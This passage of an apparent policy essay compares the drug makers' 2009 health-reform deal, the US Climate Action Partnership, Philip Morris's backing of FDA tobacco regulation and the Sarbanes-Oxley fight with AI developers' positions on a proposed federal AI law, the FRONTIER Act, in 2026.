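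The drug makers and the administration kept to the main terms of their deal until the law passed. The drug makers paid for advertising in favour of reform and accepted the discounts, and the administration protected them from price negotiation. Whether the law cost the industry exactly $80 billion is unconfirmed, because the final text also changed several rebates and fees.

Broockman treats this as a case of overstated support. He thinks many of the companies would have preferred no law, even to one containing their concessions. Swenson's article extends his argument for sincere support to 2010, but the evidence he summarises is about what health insurance means for businesses in general, not what drug makers wanted. If Broockman is right, the companies kept a bargain they did not like. They had good reasons to, because the law would bring millions of newly insured customers they could not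 get any other way, and walking out would have invited a harsher bill.

The protection depended on continued political support, because the people who made the 2009 promise could not bind a later Congress. In 2018 Congress raised the discount from 50% to 70%. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which for the first time required Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs, and several drug makers sued to stop it.

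### The US Climate Action Partnership

In January 2007 the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of large companies and environmental organisations, called for a national cap-and-trade system, which would limit greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. Its members included BP, Duke Energy, Alcoa and Caterpillar, and ConocoPhillips joined a few months later. *Corporate Policy Preferences in the EU and the US* notes that observers widely saw the group's launch as a major change in corporate America's position, since American companies had until then promoted voluntary commitments.

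The Partnership went well beyond support in principle in January 2009, when it published a joint plan for legislation. The climate bill by Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, two House Democrats, followed that plan closely, and the House passed it in June 2009 by 219 to 212. WRI, an environmental research group, records that some large energy and manufacturing companies supported the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce and the NAM opposed it.

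BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the Partnership in February 2010. The two oil companies complained about how the legislation treated transport fuels and natural gas. Their complaint had merit, because the House bill gave electricity companies many more free permits than it gave oil refiners. The principle behind the bill had suited all the members in 2007, but the bill itself helped some of them at the expense of others.

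The climate bill's prospects had also worsened. A month earlier, Republicans had won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which cost Democrats the 60th vote they needed to end debate. The health bill survived that loss because the Senate had already passed its version in December, but the climate bill had not reached a Senate vote. The companies had less reason to stay in a coalition whose bill was likely to fail, and the Senate abandoned the effort that summer. The Environmental Protection Agency could still regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, which many firms considered a worse alternative. But such rules would take years, and companies could fight them in court, so the threat did not keep the companies in the coalition.

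Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, questions the common assumption that firms preferred market-based climate rules to the status quo. The departures are consistent with his doubt but don't prove it. A company that sincerely wanted cap and trade could still have left because it objected to how permits would be distributed. Other members of the Partnership, including Duke Energy, also stayed.

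### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, then spent most of the decade asking Congress to give the FDA that authority. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bills. The campaign succeeded in June 2009, when President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

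The Act lets the FDA set standards for tobacco products, review new ones before sale and restrict their marketing. It also banned cigarettes with fruit or sweet flavours, though not menthol. But it does not let the FDA ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, so Philip Morris accepted regulation with a legal guarantee that the agency could not abolish its main product.

Philip Morris's rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's best-selling brand. The company sold about half the country's cigarettes, and limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from a famous one. A large company could also more easily afford the scientific work the FDA would require for a new product. This is the kind of interest Swenson has in mind, where a law burdens a company but burdens its competitors more.

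Philip Morris kept its position for years, through failed bills, changes in control of Congress and a 2008 veto threat from President George W. Bush's administration. It did not need the rest of the industry to agree, and the benefit it expected did not depend on which party was in power. When several rivals sued in August 2009 to overturn the marketing limits, it did not join them. But it later challenged how the FDA used its powers, suing the agency in 2015 alongside R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard over guidance on changes to products and their labels.

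### A crisis: the accounting law of 2002

Unlike the outcomes of those three fights, the outcome of the Sarbanes-Oxley fight depended on a sudden disaster. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001, and critics blamed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Paul Sarbanes, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote a bill to put auditors under an independent board and stop them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The accounting profession lobbied hard against it. In April 2002 the House passed a milder bill by Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, and for a while it seemed possible that Sarbanes's bill would fail.

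On 25 June WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. Resistance in Congress then collapsed, and the Senate approved Sarbanes's bill by 97 to 0 on 15 July. Ten days later both chambers passed a final version close to it, with three votes against in the House and none in the Senate. President Bush signed it on 30 July.

Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, offers a general explanation for such reversals: the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence business has over it. Politicians will leave technical rules to the industry when voters aren't paying attention, but will not risk defending an unpopular industry when they are. Similarly, according to American Affairs, Mark Smith's study of more than 2,000 issues on which the Chamber of Commerce took a position found that the Chamber tended to lose unless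 it had public support.

Enron had angered the public, but in 2002 Congress went six months without agreeing on a strict law. WorldCom collapsed a week after Sarbanes's committee had approved his bill, so senators who wanted to act had a finished text ready. Without such a text, a scandal may not lead to a law. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Culpepper and Taeku Lee about their book on corporate scandals, describes the record of turning scandal into policy as mixed, especially in the United States.

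The business groups that gave way in 2002 still objected to the law's cost, and they raised it again once attention had moved on. Companies complained most about the section requiring an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed that requirement for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The independent board and most of the rest of the law survived. This is consistent with Culpepper's later finding that business lobbying on low-profile issues remains active even in a noisier political climate. FAOS (2021), a Danish labour-market research centre, summarises related work showing that companies try to keep such issues quiet.

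| | Drug makers | Climate Action Partnership | Philip Morris | Accounting reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden crisis | No | No | No | Yes, WorldCom |
| Terms | Agreed sum and concessions; no public contract | Joint published plan | Successive bills | None; business resisted |
| Benefit available only through the law | Newly insured customers | A single national permit market | A regulator that cannot ban cigarettes | Little beyond investors' restored trust |
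| Worse alternative | A bill with price negotiation | Federal rules, but slow and open to challenge | Not decisive | Public blame for blocking reform |
| Industry unity | High | Low once permits were shared out | Low, but the company could act alone | Broke down under pressure |
| Political control | Democrats lost the 60th Senate vote, but only after the Senate had passed its bill | Democrats lost the 60th Senate vote before the Senate had voted on a bill | Changed without moving the company | Unchanged |
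| Result | Main terms kept until enactment | Three members left; no law | Support held; law passed | Opposition collapsed; law passed |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Accepting audits in return for preemption would resemble the drug makers' exchange, but the AI developers have lacked a partner who could get such a deal enacted. PhRMA negotiated with a president who wanted the law and a committee chairman whose party controlled both chambers. In 2026 the president saw no need for Congress to regulate AI, the two main House sponsors diverged after the election, and the Senate talks stalled. No developer is known to have agreed with anyone in a similar position on a duty and the terms for accepting it. Drug makers also needed a law to get their new customers, whereas developers may get some relief from state rules through the administration's lawsuits.

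The Climate Action Partnership is a better guide to the risks of the next Congress. Its members had agreed on more detail than the AI developers have, yet three of them left once the bill's text divided them and it no longer had the votes to pass. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could divide developers the same way, because it would keep the audits but remove most of the protection from state law. However, a strict climate law was becoming less likely in early 2010, so companies had little to lose by leaving, whereas the 2026 election has made strict AI rules somewhat more likely.

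Critics often suspect the largest AI developers of wanting rules that would hurt their smaller rivals, as Philip Morris's competitors alleged about the tobacco law. The FRONTIER Act gives this suspicion limited support, because its heaviest duties would fall only on the very largest developers and start-ups would have much less to do.

WorldCom's fraud helped an accounting bill pass, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not do the same for AI legislation. The fraud cost investors billions and followed another famous collapse, and the Senate already had a bill ready for a vote. The FRONTIER Act appeared only a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the senators negotiating their own bill never published a text. Accountants fought the strict accounting bill until they were bound to lose, while OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for federal rules in June, before the public knew of any break-in.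 That timing makes the companies' support in principle harder to dismiss as panic, but it is little guide to the terms they would accept.

Broockman's comparison over time gives mixed results here. After the Democrats' victory, OpenAI reportedly returned to supporting chip controls and Anthropic accepted a federal floor, much as business groups spoke favorably of health insurance after November 1964. But OpenAI had backed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September, when Republicans still controlled Congress and the president opposed new rules, so the election result can't explain that step. That summer's incidents also complicate the comparison, because the companies had learned something alarming about their own models in 2026, while only the political situation had changed in 1965.

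Comparing what developers tell different audiences is harder, because much of what they have told lawmakers is known only from unnamed sources. Broockman could read Byrnes's memos and the NAM's files, and Swenson could read the car workers' papers. The only comparable AI company document that is public is Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

If Congress passes a law, the accounting case is a reason to watch what companies do afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would leave the Commerce Department to decide how verifiers qualify and when a developer must correct a problem a verifier finds. Few voters will follow that process, and a developer that had praised audits in public could lobby the department for weaker ones.
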